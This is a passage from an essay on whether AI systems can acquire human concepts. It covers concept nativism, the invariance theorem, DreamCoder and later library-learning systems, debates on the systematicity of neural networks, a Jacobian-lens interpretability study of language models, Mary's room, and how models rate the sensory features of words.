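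The measure is less reliable for simple concepts. T(c) depends on the language used to specify the concept, and its value in two languages can differ by a constant number of bits. That constant hardly matters for a book, but for a 20-bit concept it could exceed 20 bits, and then even the sign of T(c) − R(c) would be arbitrary.

It also brings Rule and Piantadosi closer to Rey than their tone suggests. Both sides hold that what a person can express in principle stays the same while access to it improves. They disagree about whether having a concept means being able to express it in principle or having access to it. A test of an AI measures access, so a system can score far below human level on a task even if its expressive power is as great as possible.

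### Running every program and thinking about foxes

One objection is that a machine could run every computation and still be unable to think about foxes. Suppose two computers run the same recognition program, one on pictures from a camera in a wood and the other on pictures from a video game. Each stores a symbol when it detects a pointed red face and a bushy tail. Although the computations are identical, the first computer's symbol is about foxes, if it is about anything, and the second's is about figures in a game. If that is right, computation alone does not determine which concept a system has, and being able to run every computation is not the same as having every concept.

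Rule and Piantadosi say that their argument does not depend on any particular theory of what gives concepts their content. That is true of their claim that concepts have internal structure, but their claim that people have no expressive power left to gain does depend on such a theory. Fodor held that DOG represents dogs because dogs reliably cause it to occur in the mind. On such a view, a new causal connection can add a concept without adding a computation. The causal theory explains little about number concepts, because numbers cause nothing, but it is strongest for concepts of animals.

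People make such connections easily. The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence suggested that when a child meets an unfamiliar kind of animal, she introduces a new symbol for it and assumes that its members share some hidden nature, which she can investigate later. In Carey's example, a child sees her first kangaroo and forms a concept that means roughly "the same kind of animal as that one". She doesn't define the concept by pouches and long tails, because she is prepared to find out that she was wrong about any of these features. Carey counts this as an increase in expressive power, since the child could not think about kangaroos before.

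Daniel Weiskopf described a related route in 2008. A person may think of something under a description, such as "the thing I had for lunch", and then introduce the symbol SANDWICH for things of that kind. If she has pizza tomorrow, the description will apply to pizza, but SANDWICH will still apply to sandwiches. The symbol is therefore more than an abbreviation, because it represents something the description did not.

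A follower of Fodor can say these are cases of triggering. Margolis and Laurence reply that much learning involves no hypothesis testing. For example, a person can memorise a telephone number, and an animal that becomes ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid it afterwards.

Carey's favourite example is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. The young bird observes which part of the night sky stays still while the rest turns, and stores the pattern of stars there as north. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn about a different point, the birds later steered by that point. The bird never compares alternatives, but what it stores depends on relevant evidence, unlike a change caused by a blow to the head. Rule and Piantadosi answer that the bird may already have a concept of north and only be learning where north is. The example is therefore stronger evidence against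 the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing than for the claim that animals learn new concepts.

For a machine, a missing concept of this type is usually easy to add. The machine needs some contact with foxes, or with people who talk about them, and it must be able to introduce a new symbol and connect it to what it has encountered. The card program can't introduce a new symbol because its list of primitives is closed. A universal computer sealed in a box has no such contact, and a more powerful logic would not provide it.

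## Programs that add words to their own language

A Turing-universal language can define every concept that is a computation, and Rule and Piantadosi believe human minds can already do the same. But there are infinitely many universal languages, from Python to notations with two symbols, and a machine's designer still has to pick one. These languages differ enormously in how long a learner needs to find the expression it is looking for. Two theorems suggest that the choice of language hardly matters, but neither takes this search time into account.

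### How far two universal languages can differ

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered the *invariance theorem* in the 1960s. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language A that prints x. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that for every x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The proof uses the fact that A is universal, so a programmer can write an interpreter in A that reads and runs programs in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that prints x. The combined program is longer than the B program by the length of the interpreter, c, which depends on the two languages but not on x. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the longer interpreter. Changing the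 programming language therefore changes the weights in the universal prior by at most a constant factor.

As with Rule and Piantadosi's measure of possession, the constant matters most for small concepts. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits and a concept takes 120 bits in B, the theorem guarantees only that the concept takes at most 100,120 bits in A.

A designer can also make any chosen concept short. If the concept needs a million bits in a universal language B, the designer can define a new language in which the program "0" produces that concept, and any program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its symbols as B code. The new language is still universal, but the chosen concept now takes one bit, and everything else takes at most one bit more than in B. Adding a word to a universal language always leaves its expressive power unchanged while making some expressions shorter and others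 longer.

### Translation "up to an offline compilation"

The invariance theorem is about printing objects. In *A Theory of Formalisms for Representing Knowledge*, Zhang, Jiang and Quan (2025) proved a related result about the languages AI systems use to store knowledge. They hoped to settle two old disputes: whether a system should hold its knowledge as statements or as procedures, and whether it should use logical sentences or neural network weights.

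They define a knowledge base by the answers it gives. It is a set of pairs, each consisting of a database of observed facts and a query that follows from those facts together with the stored knowledge. Two systems that give the same answers therefore have the same knowledge base, however they work inside. The set has to include every query that is a logical truth, everything that an answer implies, and the conjunction of any two answers from the same database. New observations may not remove an answer, and renaming the objects may not change one. The other definitions build on this:

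- A *formalism* is a collection of written theories, each of which stands for a knowledge base. A program must be able to check whether a string is a legal theory. A single program must also be able to confirm every correct answer of every theory, though it may run forever when a query does not follow.
- One formalism is *reducible* to another if a program can translate each of its theories into a theory of the other with the same knowledge base.
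- A formalism is *universal* if every formalism is reducible to it.
- Two formalisms are *recursively isomorphic* if a program can pair off their theories, with none left over on either side, so that the theories in each pair have the same knowledge base.

Zhang and colleagues built a universal formalism out of Turing machines and proved that all universal formalisms are recursively isomorphic. The same holds for weaker formalisms that can translate each other's theories, provided a program can find infinitely many equivalents of each theory. In first-order logic this is easy, because φ is equivalent to "φ and φ", "φ and φ and φ", and so on. They conclude that all universal formalisms are the same "up to an offline compilation", and that in theory either all these approaches lead to artificial general intelligence or none does.

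The qualification about compilation means that someone translates the whole theory before the system goes into use. The definitions require a program that does the translation, but they don't limit how long it runs, how long the translated theory is or how long the system then takes to answer a query. Zhang and colleagues point out that translating into their Turing-machine formalism takes time proportional to the length of the theory, but they give no such bound for translation in the other direction. Their further claim that equally expressive formalisms perform similarly in matters such as speed of reasoning therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

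A system that learns can't just compile its theory once in advance, because the theory keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues note that any operation on the theories of one formalism has a counterpart in every isomorphic one. Their example is gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their weights. One can always construct the counterpart by translating the theory, making the adjustment and translating back. But a small adjustment in one formalism may rewrite the whole theory in another. McCarthy raised the same problem in 1959, when he asked for a language in which interesting changes in behaviour can be expressed simply.

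### 120 bits or ten

Suppose a universal language has 16 distinct symbols, and a concept takes 30 symbols to write in it. Choosing one of 16 symbols takes four bits, so specifying the concept takes 30 × 4 = 120 bits. If the learner already has a name for the concept in a vocabulary of 1,024 words, specifying it takes ten bits.

Both languages can express the concept, but a learner that tries every expression of the right length could find it in practice only in the second case. In the first case, it has 2¹²⁰ candidates, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, and would need about 40 billion billion years at a billion candidates per second. In the second case, it has 1,024 candidates and would need about a millionth of a second at the same speed.

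The learner can't name a concept it has never found, but it can work up to the concept in stages. Suppose the 30 symbols consist of six fragments of five symbols each, and each fragment solves some easier task by itself. Finding a fragment means searching at most 16⁵ candidates, or about a million. Adding the six fragments as new words brings the vocabulary to 22 items, and the whole concept is then one of 22⁶, or about 113 million, strings of six items. The entire search now covers about 120 million candidates and takes an eighth of a second. This approach works only if the easier tasks are available.

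Adding words also gives the learner more to choose from at every step, which lengthens any concept it still has to spell out in the original symbols. With 16 equally likely symbols, each choice takes four bits, so a concept spelled out in 30 symbols takes 120 bits. If the vocabulary grows to 1,024 equally likely words, each choice takes ten bits and the same concept takes 300. The larger vocabulary shortens an expression only if each word replaces more than two and a half of the original symbols on average. A designer can reduce the added length by making some choices more probable than others. If the 16 original symbols together get half the probability, each takes five bits and each of the other words takes about eleven, so the spelled-out concept takes 150 bits. A learner should therefore add words sparingly and learn when to expect each one.

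### How DreamCoder builds a library

The program that learned the number words began with 15 primitives, which Piantadosi and his colleagues had selected. DreamCoder, a system for writing programs from examples, chooses most of its vocabulary itself. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle with three phases, which they named after waking and sleeping:

1. While "awake", the system tries to solve a batch of tasks. A typical task is a few pairs of inputs and outputs, such as [7 2 3] and [4 3 8], and the system has to find a program that turns each input into its output. It tries candidate programs in order of probability, as a neural network estimates it from the examples.
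2. In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new primitives.
3. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the neural network on tasks it has solved and on new ones, which it makes up by running random programs from the current library.

The abstraction phase measures usefulness by compression. The system searches for the library that minimises the combined length of the library and the solutions rewritten with it. A fragment that occurs only once lengthens the library by as much as it shortens the solutions, so adding it doesn't reduce the combined length.

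Useful fragments often don't appear in the original code. In one example, DreamCoder had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. It had written both solutions from scratch using recursion, and the two programs had no useful piece in common. It therefore searched through rewritten versions of each program that do the same thing, about 10¹⁴ in this case. One pair of versions shared a fragment that applies any given operation to every item of a list, a function programmers call "map". A compact data structure let DreamCoder find this fragment in minutes without listing all the versions.

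Later words build on earlier ones. On list problems, the system first learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest item, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. The sorting program consists of five calls to the library, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

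They describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth. The neural network brings breadth back down, as the uneven probabilities did in the example with 1,024 words.

### With and without the library

Ellis and colleagues applied DreamCoder to eight domains. It processed lists, edited text, drew pictures with a simulated pen, built towers of toy blocks, described text patterns such as phone numbers, and fitted equations to curves. In the other two domains, it learned physical laws and the basic techniques of recursive programming.

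In a later paper also called *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the full system with one version that could not add to its library and another that had no neural network. The full system solved nearly all the new drawing and tower-building tasks, while neither reduced version ever solved more than 60 per cent. In one text-pattern task, the input was five American phone numbers, such as "(608) 819-2220". The full system inferred the right pattern of brackets, digits and hyphen. The version with a fixed library allowed any character in place of the opening bracket and the hyphen, so it generated strings like "m627) 674,0602".

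Some other results are harder to interpret. On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder's success rate rose from 3.7 per cent before learning to 79.6 per cent after, but the neural network also improved over that period, so the gain was not due to the library alone. Across domains, runs with deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.79). Part of this correlation may arise because a system that solves more tasks has more solutions to extract fragments from, and so can build a deeper library.

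Ellis and colleagues' cleanest test of library learning was on recursive programming, where they did not use the neural network. The system started with about a dozen primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, plus an operator for recursion. It solved all 20 introductory programming exercises it was given after about five days on 64 processors. It reinvented "fold" and "unfold", general operations for taking lists apart and building them up, and defined its other recursive functions in terms of these. An earlier system, EC², which had a simpler way of finding fragments, built a larger library of less general functions and failed on the harder exercises.

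The advantage was smaller in physics. DreamCoder started with only list operations and arithmetic, and was given numerical data on 60 laws and identities. It learned vector operations and then a general inverse-square formula, which it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force. Its best run solved 93.3 per cent of the tasks, but it averaged 84.3 per cent over five runs, while EC² averaged 81.1 per cent over three runs.

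The new words were all abbreviations, so they could not fill any gap in DreamCoder's starting language, a limit Fodor described in 1975. For fitting curves, the system had addition, multiplication, division and adjustable numbers, which can produce only ratios of polynomials. Such a curve crosses zero only finitely many times unless it is zero throughout. A sine wave crosses zero infinitely often, so no library built from these operations contains one.

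A universal starting language avoids such gaps, but starting with as little as possible is slow. The recursive programming experiment took nearly a year of processor time to learn functions found in any programming textbook. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommended building in a rich stock of generally useful concepts. The tasks also need to range from easy to hard, and the words that help with the easy ones have to help with the hard ones too. If the easy tasks were about lists and the hard ones about networks, the system would learn nothing it could use on the hard ones.

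### Libraries for language models

Later systems kept the cycle but changed parts of it. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) describes three of them. Stitch searches for good fragments more directly, Babble merges similar pieces of code, and LILO has a language model propose some of the programs. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) extends the approach to numerical code.

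Other researchers have questioned compressing past solutions. DreamCoder extracts fragments from the solutions it happened to find, and a different set of solutions might have allowed a better library. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead studies how to find a library in which every task has *some* solution, and proves that algorithms can solve certain versions of this problem. Fragments that shorten past programs may also be useless for later tasks. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and models form abstractions one task at a time, when they don't know which tasks will come next.

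TroVE and LEGO-Prover use large language models to build libraries of tools or proven lemmas while working on mathematics, and their developers reported better results. But *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that neither system directly reused the tools it had learned. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) suggested that the apparent benefits might come from extra computation, since a model that also writes lemmas spends longer on the problem. The paper identified no evaluation of such a system that had controlled for the extra computation.

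More recent results look better for libraries. *DreamProver* (2026) has a language model alternate between breaking theorems into smaller goals and generalising the intermediate results into reusable lemmas. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for proofs that software is correct. In one example, a model has written and verified a program that sorts numbers by their last digit. VeriBase generalises the program to sort by an arbitrary criterion and adapts the theorems about it, and a proof checker confirms that the adapted theorems hold.

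VeriBase built a library of 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems. On three benchmarks that had not contributed to it, the library raised the average success rate from 63.0 to 73.0 per cent and cut the average completion time by 13.2 per cent. The shorter times suggest that the models did not succeed more often merely by working longer, although building a library also takes computation. On a fourth benchmark, which consists of large software projects, the researchers replaced the supporting theorems written by human developers with theorems from VeriBase. One model, GLM 5.2, then solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent with the human theorems. The models could presumably express all these theorems before, so the ten-point gain is a fair measure of how much a ready-made vocabulary can help a system that can already express what it needs.

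### One construct too many

One reason to restrict a language is that it has so many possible expressions. In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, Parab (2026) reviews program-based models of concept learning and argues that programs are a strong candidate for a universal representation. In combinatory logic, for example, two primitives called S and K are enough for every computation. If K stands for "false" and KK for "true", the five-symbol expression SS(K(KK)) works as "or". One could in principle build any concept this way, but Parab observes that the search space is so large that researchers end up restricting it to a particular domain, which makes the language easier to search but less general. The survey dates from 2022, before most of the work with language models, but this tradeoff still exists.

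A restricted language can also make reasoning faster once the learner has the right expression. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, two specialists in knowledge representation, gave the classic example in 1984. Their small language describes kinds of things using three constructs:

| Construct | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND TALL DOCTOR) | A tall doctor |
| ALL | (ALL FRIEND DOCTOR) | Someone whose friends are all doctors |
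| SOME | (SOME PET) | Someone with at least one pet |

A reasoner's basic task is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For instance, anyone who fits the description "someone whose friends are all tall doctors" also fits "someone whose friends are all doctors." In this language, a program can decide this by looking in the first description for a match to each condition in the second. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions.

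Brachman and Levesque then added one construct, RESTR, which narrows a relation. (RESTR FRIEND TALL) means "friend who is tall", so (ALL (RESTR FRIEND TALL) DOCTOR) describes someone whose tall friends are all doctors. With RESTR in the language, checking conditions one at a time no longer works. Suppose all of Ann's friends who have a pet are doctors, and so are all of her friends whose pets are all cats. It follows that all her friends are doctors. The first condition covers friends who have a pet, and the second covers friends who have none, because "all their pets are cats" is trivially true of them. Neither condition implies the conclusion by itself, so the program has to check the two cases separately.

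A friend may or may not have each of 30 relations like PET, which gives 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. A long list of conditions might cover all of them or miss just one. Brachman and Levesque proved that answering such questions is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every possible case, for which all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. They argued that a system that must answer promptly and correctly should therefore use a language without such constructs.

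Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil replied in 1991 that the restrictions made supposedly general-purpose systems too weak for general use. A user who needs to describe Ann's friends will do it in some other notation that the system can't reason with. The proof also concerns the worst case. If most real descriptions contain two or three overlapping conditions, a program that handles them quickly and occasionally runs out of time may be more useful than one whose language can't express them.

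### Restricted languages inside a universal one

A designer can combine several languages in one system. A universal language can contain a program that reasons in Brachman and Levesque's small language, another that does arithmetic and a third that finds routes on a map. The system translates each question into the most restricted language that can state it and gets a fast answer. If none of the restricted languages can state the question, the system falls back on a general search with a time limit. The restricted languages therefore don't need to be expressively complete, because the universal language can state whatever they can't.

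The arrangement has drawbacks. The system must recognise which language suits a question, and a question about how many of Ann's friends live within an hour's drive involves all three. Learning the inner languages is also harder than learning a library. As Ellis and colleagues point out, a specialised language limits how its components can combine, whereas a library only adds components. Their neural network learned some of these limits. In a test where programs could contain only 0, 1 and addition, it learned almost never to add zero and nearly always to group sums in the same way. It therefore wasted less time on different expressions for the same number, and it could still express every number it could before. In 2021, they considered the full problem of learning a specialised language, including its data types and idioms, still open.

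Putting a restricted language inside a universal one doesn't make hard questions easy. To find out whether 30 overlapping conditions cover all of Ann's friends, a system may have to check a billion cases in any language that can express the question. The restricted language avoids this work only because it can't express the question. A person would also need a very long time to answer, so giving up on such questions doesn't put a machine below human level.

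## Language models trained on text

DreamCoder's starting vocabulary fits on a single page, and anyone could prove from that page that no expression in it draws a sine wave. The card program's primitives and the axioms of arithmetic can be checked in the same way because they are also written down. A language model's internal language has no such written specification. Engineers chose the network's layout and the training method, and training then set billions of weights. Demski advised extending a system's representation wherever it lacks a human concept, but designers can do this only if they can tell what the representation is and what it can't express.

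### Gaps in a network's possible weights

A network's architecture fixes the possible settings of its weights, so a follower of Fodor can say that the designers chose its whole hypothesis space in advance. For a very small network, we can work out exactly which hypotheses this space excludes.

A single artificial neuron that classifies the cards from the first example can learn "red and a circle" or "red or a circle", but it can never learn "red or a circle, though not both". Its first input is 1 if the card is red, its second is 1 if the card is a circle, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron multiplies the first input by a weight a and the second by a weight b, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold t. To follow the last rule, it must fire for red alone, so a > t, and for a circle alone, so b > t. Together these give a + b > 2t. It must also not fire when the card is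 neither, so t ≥ 0 and therefore 2t ≥ t. This means a + b > t, so the neuron also fires when the card is both.

Adding a neuron that fires only for red circles solves this problem. The first neuron can then subtract twice the new neuron's output from the sum of the two inputs and fire when the result is above ½.

Large networks have few gaps of this type. As the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) notes in *Language and Thought*, a large enough network can approximate any well-behaved mathematical function. The known exceptions for transformers arise because they can take only a limited number of steps before answering, and writing out intermediate steps removes most of these exceptions. So for nearly anything a designer might want to express, some setting of the weights could express it, much as a Turing-universal language could.

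But the space of weights isn't a hypothesis space in the sense Fodor's argument requires. His learner has to represent a hypothesis to test it, whereas a network in training never represents an alternative setting of its weights. The training procedure just adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the latest error. The space of weights describes what the procedure could produce, much as the space of possible genomes describes what evolution could produce.

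The best candidates for a trained model's internal representation language are its activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another, because these vary as it processes a text while its weights stay fixed. More training might supply a concept that is missing from the activations, and Demski excludes such cases with the phrase "enough processing power and training". So a concept that one model lacks does not show that its architecture has a representational gap.

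### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted in 1988 that the activations of a network could form a language. They compared two ways a machine could infer "A" from "A and B". A classical computer stores a string of symbols that contains "A" as a part, and a rule copies that part. The rule depends only on the form of the string, so it works for every sentence of that form. In a simple network, one unit stands for "A and B" and its connections activate another unit that stands for "A". The first unit does not contain the second, although the labels people give them make it look that way.

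An engineer could build a network without structured representations that infers "A" from "A and B" but not "C" from "C and D", or one that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this ruled such networks out as models of the mind, because human thought is systematic. They also offered connectionists an alternative that few wanted, which was to give networks structured representations and accept that they would only show how a brain *implements* a language of thought, as transistors implement a computer program.

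If they were right about networks, the gaps in what a network can represent would be very hard to map. The card program's three primitives and its rules of combination determine all 256 of its concepts. A network without such rules has no compositional closure, so someone looking for its gaps would have to test one thought at a time.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a pattern of activations can have structure without having separate parts. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2), Mary by (3, 1), the role of lover by (1, 1) and the role of loved one by (1, −1). To put a person in a role, it multiplies the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers in turn. John as lover gives (1, 2, 1, 2), and Mary as loved one gives (3, 1, −3, −1). Their sum, (4, 3, −2, 1), represents "John loves Mary", while "Mary loves John" is (4, 3, 2, −1). Each of the four numbers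 depends on both John and Mary, but the network can always find the lover by adding the first pair to the second pair and halving the result. For "John loves Mary", this gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1) / 2 = (1, 2), which is John.

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered that John is not really present in this pattern. A computer that stores a sentence also stores the names in it, and its rules can act on them, but Smolensky's network stores only the total. They added that a network need not use such patterns for both sentences.

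Their first objection matters little here, since later layers can use the representation of John if a fixed sum recovers it. The second is correct, but it applies to classical computers too. A programmer can easily write a grammar in which only John may be the subject of "loves". Symbols and rules make systematic thought possible but don't guarantee it, and Smolensky showed the same is true of networks.

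Whether a particular network is systematic is then a question for experiment. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "run left". In training, "jump" appeared only by itself, and the networks nearly always failed on "jump twice", which a person who knew the other commands would understand at once. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles in which the words had new meanings each time, so memorising the meanings did not help. It then combined new words about as well as people did on similar puzzles. This result comes from an artificial language with a small vocabulary, but it shows that a network can become systematic through training, even if its architecture does not require it to.

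### Is human thought language-like?

*The Best Game in Town* (2023), by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, defends the language of thought. It lists six properties of language-like representations: separate constituents, constituents that stay the same whatever role they fill, predicates combined with arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", use in many kinds of inference, and abstract content. It argues from experiments on perception, infants and animals that these properties tend to occur together, which would be surprising if they did not come from one format. Each property can be tested for separately, so the list is also useful to someone who doubts the paper's conclusion. For example, Smolensky's patterns let John keep the same numbers in both roles, but they don't by themselves provide a "not".

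Gualtiero Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, reaches a much narrower conclusion. He requires less of a language-like system than Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors do. For him, such a system needs parts that act as subjects and predicates, and ways to combine them into simple sentences and then complex ones. But a brain can process such representations only if it has suitable hardware. In the classical version of the hypothesis, which he attributes to Fodor and others, mental symbols are digital, like those in an ordinary computer. Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules this out.

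In the version he finds well supported, some human representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, while the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally. He compares it to the view that people think in language when they experience talking silently to themselves. He thinks it is much harder to show that a language of thought covers most cognition in many species, including insects.

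Piccinini's case against digital symbols in the brain doesn't apply to language models, because they run on digital hardware. His conclusion matters more for the human side of the comparison. If only a small part of human thinking is language-like, no list of human primitives could be the standard for expressive completeness, and a designer would be comparing two systems whose representations nobody has written down.

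### What language adds to a network

Rothschild argues that language models are evidence about the value of language for thinking. He claims that the only AI systems that can reason across many subjects, such as physical objects, numbers and people's aims, are those trained extensively on natural language. Systems trained without it can excel, but only at narrow tasks such as driving cars or playing board games.

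His explanation is that text is compressed. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft at the quality of a poor video call takes about 12 million. A system that predicts video also has to account for details such as the colour of the thief's coat and the movement of the leaves. Text leaves out most of what doesn't matter to people, so there are far fewer possible continuations.

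Rothschild argues that expressive power can't explain the difference, because a large network is flexible enough without language. This fits McCarthy's view that a general language is of little use unless it expresses interesting ideas simply. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* adds that many generations developed the abstractions in a language. A child or a network that learns the language gains concepts, such as exact numbers, that it would have been unlikely to find alone.

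Rothschild says that a video or game-playing system could refute his claim by reasoning as broadly as a language model without any training on language. He wrote the chapter in 2024 and thinks later developments support his claim, but no one has done a controlled comparison by training two otherwise identical systems on equally rich data, with and without language. Companies have also spent a great deal of money on training networks with text. As he acknowledges, animals and infants reason about several subjects without words, so language can't be necessary for such reasoning in general.

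Even if he is right, the claim is about the material a model learns from. It leaves open whether the model's own representations are like words, because a network turns its input into numbers at the first layer and numbers back into words only at the last.

### Words that a model has not said

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for words in the layers between a model's input and output. They worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on other Claude models.

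Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to one token's list of numbers, or vector, in an intermediate layer would change the vectors in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the answer over a thousand texts. For each intermediate layer, this gives a table of numbers

J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(intermediate vector).

Multiplying an intermediate vector by J estimates how the remaining layers would usually transform it. The model's normal last step then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method is called the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like J is called a Jacobian. J is averaged across texts because, in a single text, a vector may make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging leaves the vector's general tendency to make the word more likely when the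 context suits it.

The lens often picks out words that appear in neither the input nor the answer. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers. To test whether the model used this representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the vectors with an equal amount of "ant". The answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

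Another experiment tests whether one representation can serve in many combinations, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way while the model completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers became correct for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Even the higher success rate, about half, is far below what a classical computer would achieve by replacing one symbol with another, though some of the failures may come from the lens rather than the model.

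About 25 of these representations are typically active at any position, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest at each position over most of the middle layers, accuracy on questions that depended on an unstated step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did better at arithmetic when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

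Gurnee and colleagues compare the arrangement to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a store of information that many processes in the brain can use. The comparison is loose in some respects, because the theory describes signals that circulate in the brain, whereas a transformer passes signals forward through its layers. The findings about concepts don't depend on the comparison. The study used models from the researchers' own company, but outsiders can apply the method to open models, and the blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

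### Why the lens cannot find a gap

Some of the same study's results show why a designer couldn't use the lens as a list of a model's concepts to find which ones are missing.

To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in roughly the right places, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at many positions, and swapping them changed the answer. Swapping the numbers while the model was only continuing the text did not change where it broke the line. For that task, the model was using the length in a form that the lens did not pick up.

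In a similar test with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" among the model's unspoken words. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. One model can thus represent the same fact in at least two ways, only one of which is available for answering questions. Dennett's example of a chess program that kept bringing its queen out early raised the possibility that a habit might not depend on any explicit representation. The model's habit of continuing in Spanish does depend on information inside the network, but reading its unspoken words would not reveal that information.

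The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token in its fixed vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate entries. A concept that people have no word for would not show up under any name. Gurnee and colleagues describe methods for finding longer phrases but think these methods need more work.

The most important limitation for the debate over systematicity is that the lens outputs an unordered collection of words. If it showed "John", "loves" and "Mary", nobody could tell who loved whom. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model binds its concepts together in a further structure that their method misses. Smolensky's example shows how a network could do this. The experiments therefore support the claim that networks have reusable constituents, but they do not show what rules combine them. Without those rules,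 nobody can calculate what the constituents can express.

Someone who suspects a gap in a particular model's concepts has to start with a human concept the model might lack and test for it. For a model trained only on text, the obvious candidates are concepts that people seem to learn through their senses.

### Mary and the tomato

The philosopher Frank Jackson described the best-known case in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything that physics and biology can teach about colour, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts about experience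 are not physical.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something, but argued that she gains abilities rather than a fact. On their view, she can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability on first riding one. Others, including Brian Loar, held that she gains a new concept of something she already knew about under a scientific description. When she thinks "so this is what red looks like", her thought may be about the same brain state she had studied for years, but she could not have had that thought in the room. Daniel Dennett rejected the premise that she learns something. He argued that people underestimate what it would mean to know all the physical facts, and that a Mary who really knew them would not be fooled by a blue banana. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

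Each answer has a different consequence for expressive completeness. If Mary gains only an ability, her internal language had no gap, but there were things she couldn't do. If she gains a concept, neither a complete scientific vocabulary nor a language that can define every computation is enough to express everything people can think. If she learns a nonphysical fact, she presumably also needs a new concept to think about it.

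A more powerful logic would not have helped her in any of these cases, but looking at a tomato did. Her brain was ready to form the concept and lacked only the experience. A child can similarly form a concept of kangaroos by meeting one, though the child could also have learned about them from a book. The equivalent fix for a machine would be a camera. Jackson's example doesn't answer whether a machine with a camera would have any experience of red.

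It is also hard to find a practical task that Mary must do badly. In her room she could sort tomatoes with an instrument that measures wavelengths. She could predict which paints people would find similar and what they would say about a sunset. If her instruments are good enough, the missing concept may hinder her only on questions about what seeing red is like.

A text-only language model lacks even Mary's experience of black and white, and it learns only what people have written, not everything there is to know. People blind from birth are a better comparison. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such people represented colour concepts, and answered questions about them, much as sighted people do. Much of what we know about colour is evidently conveyed through language.

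### How people and models rate 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much of a concept a model can learn from text. They used two collections of ratings from other researchers. In the first, 829 participants rated 5,553 English words on general features, such as how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete the thing is. In the second, 3,500 participants rated how much people experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections had 4,442 words in common.

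Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Each model rated the words four times. At first the models responded that they had no bodies and could not say how much they experienced a flower by smelling it, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience it that way.

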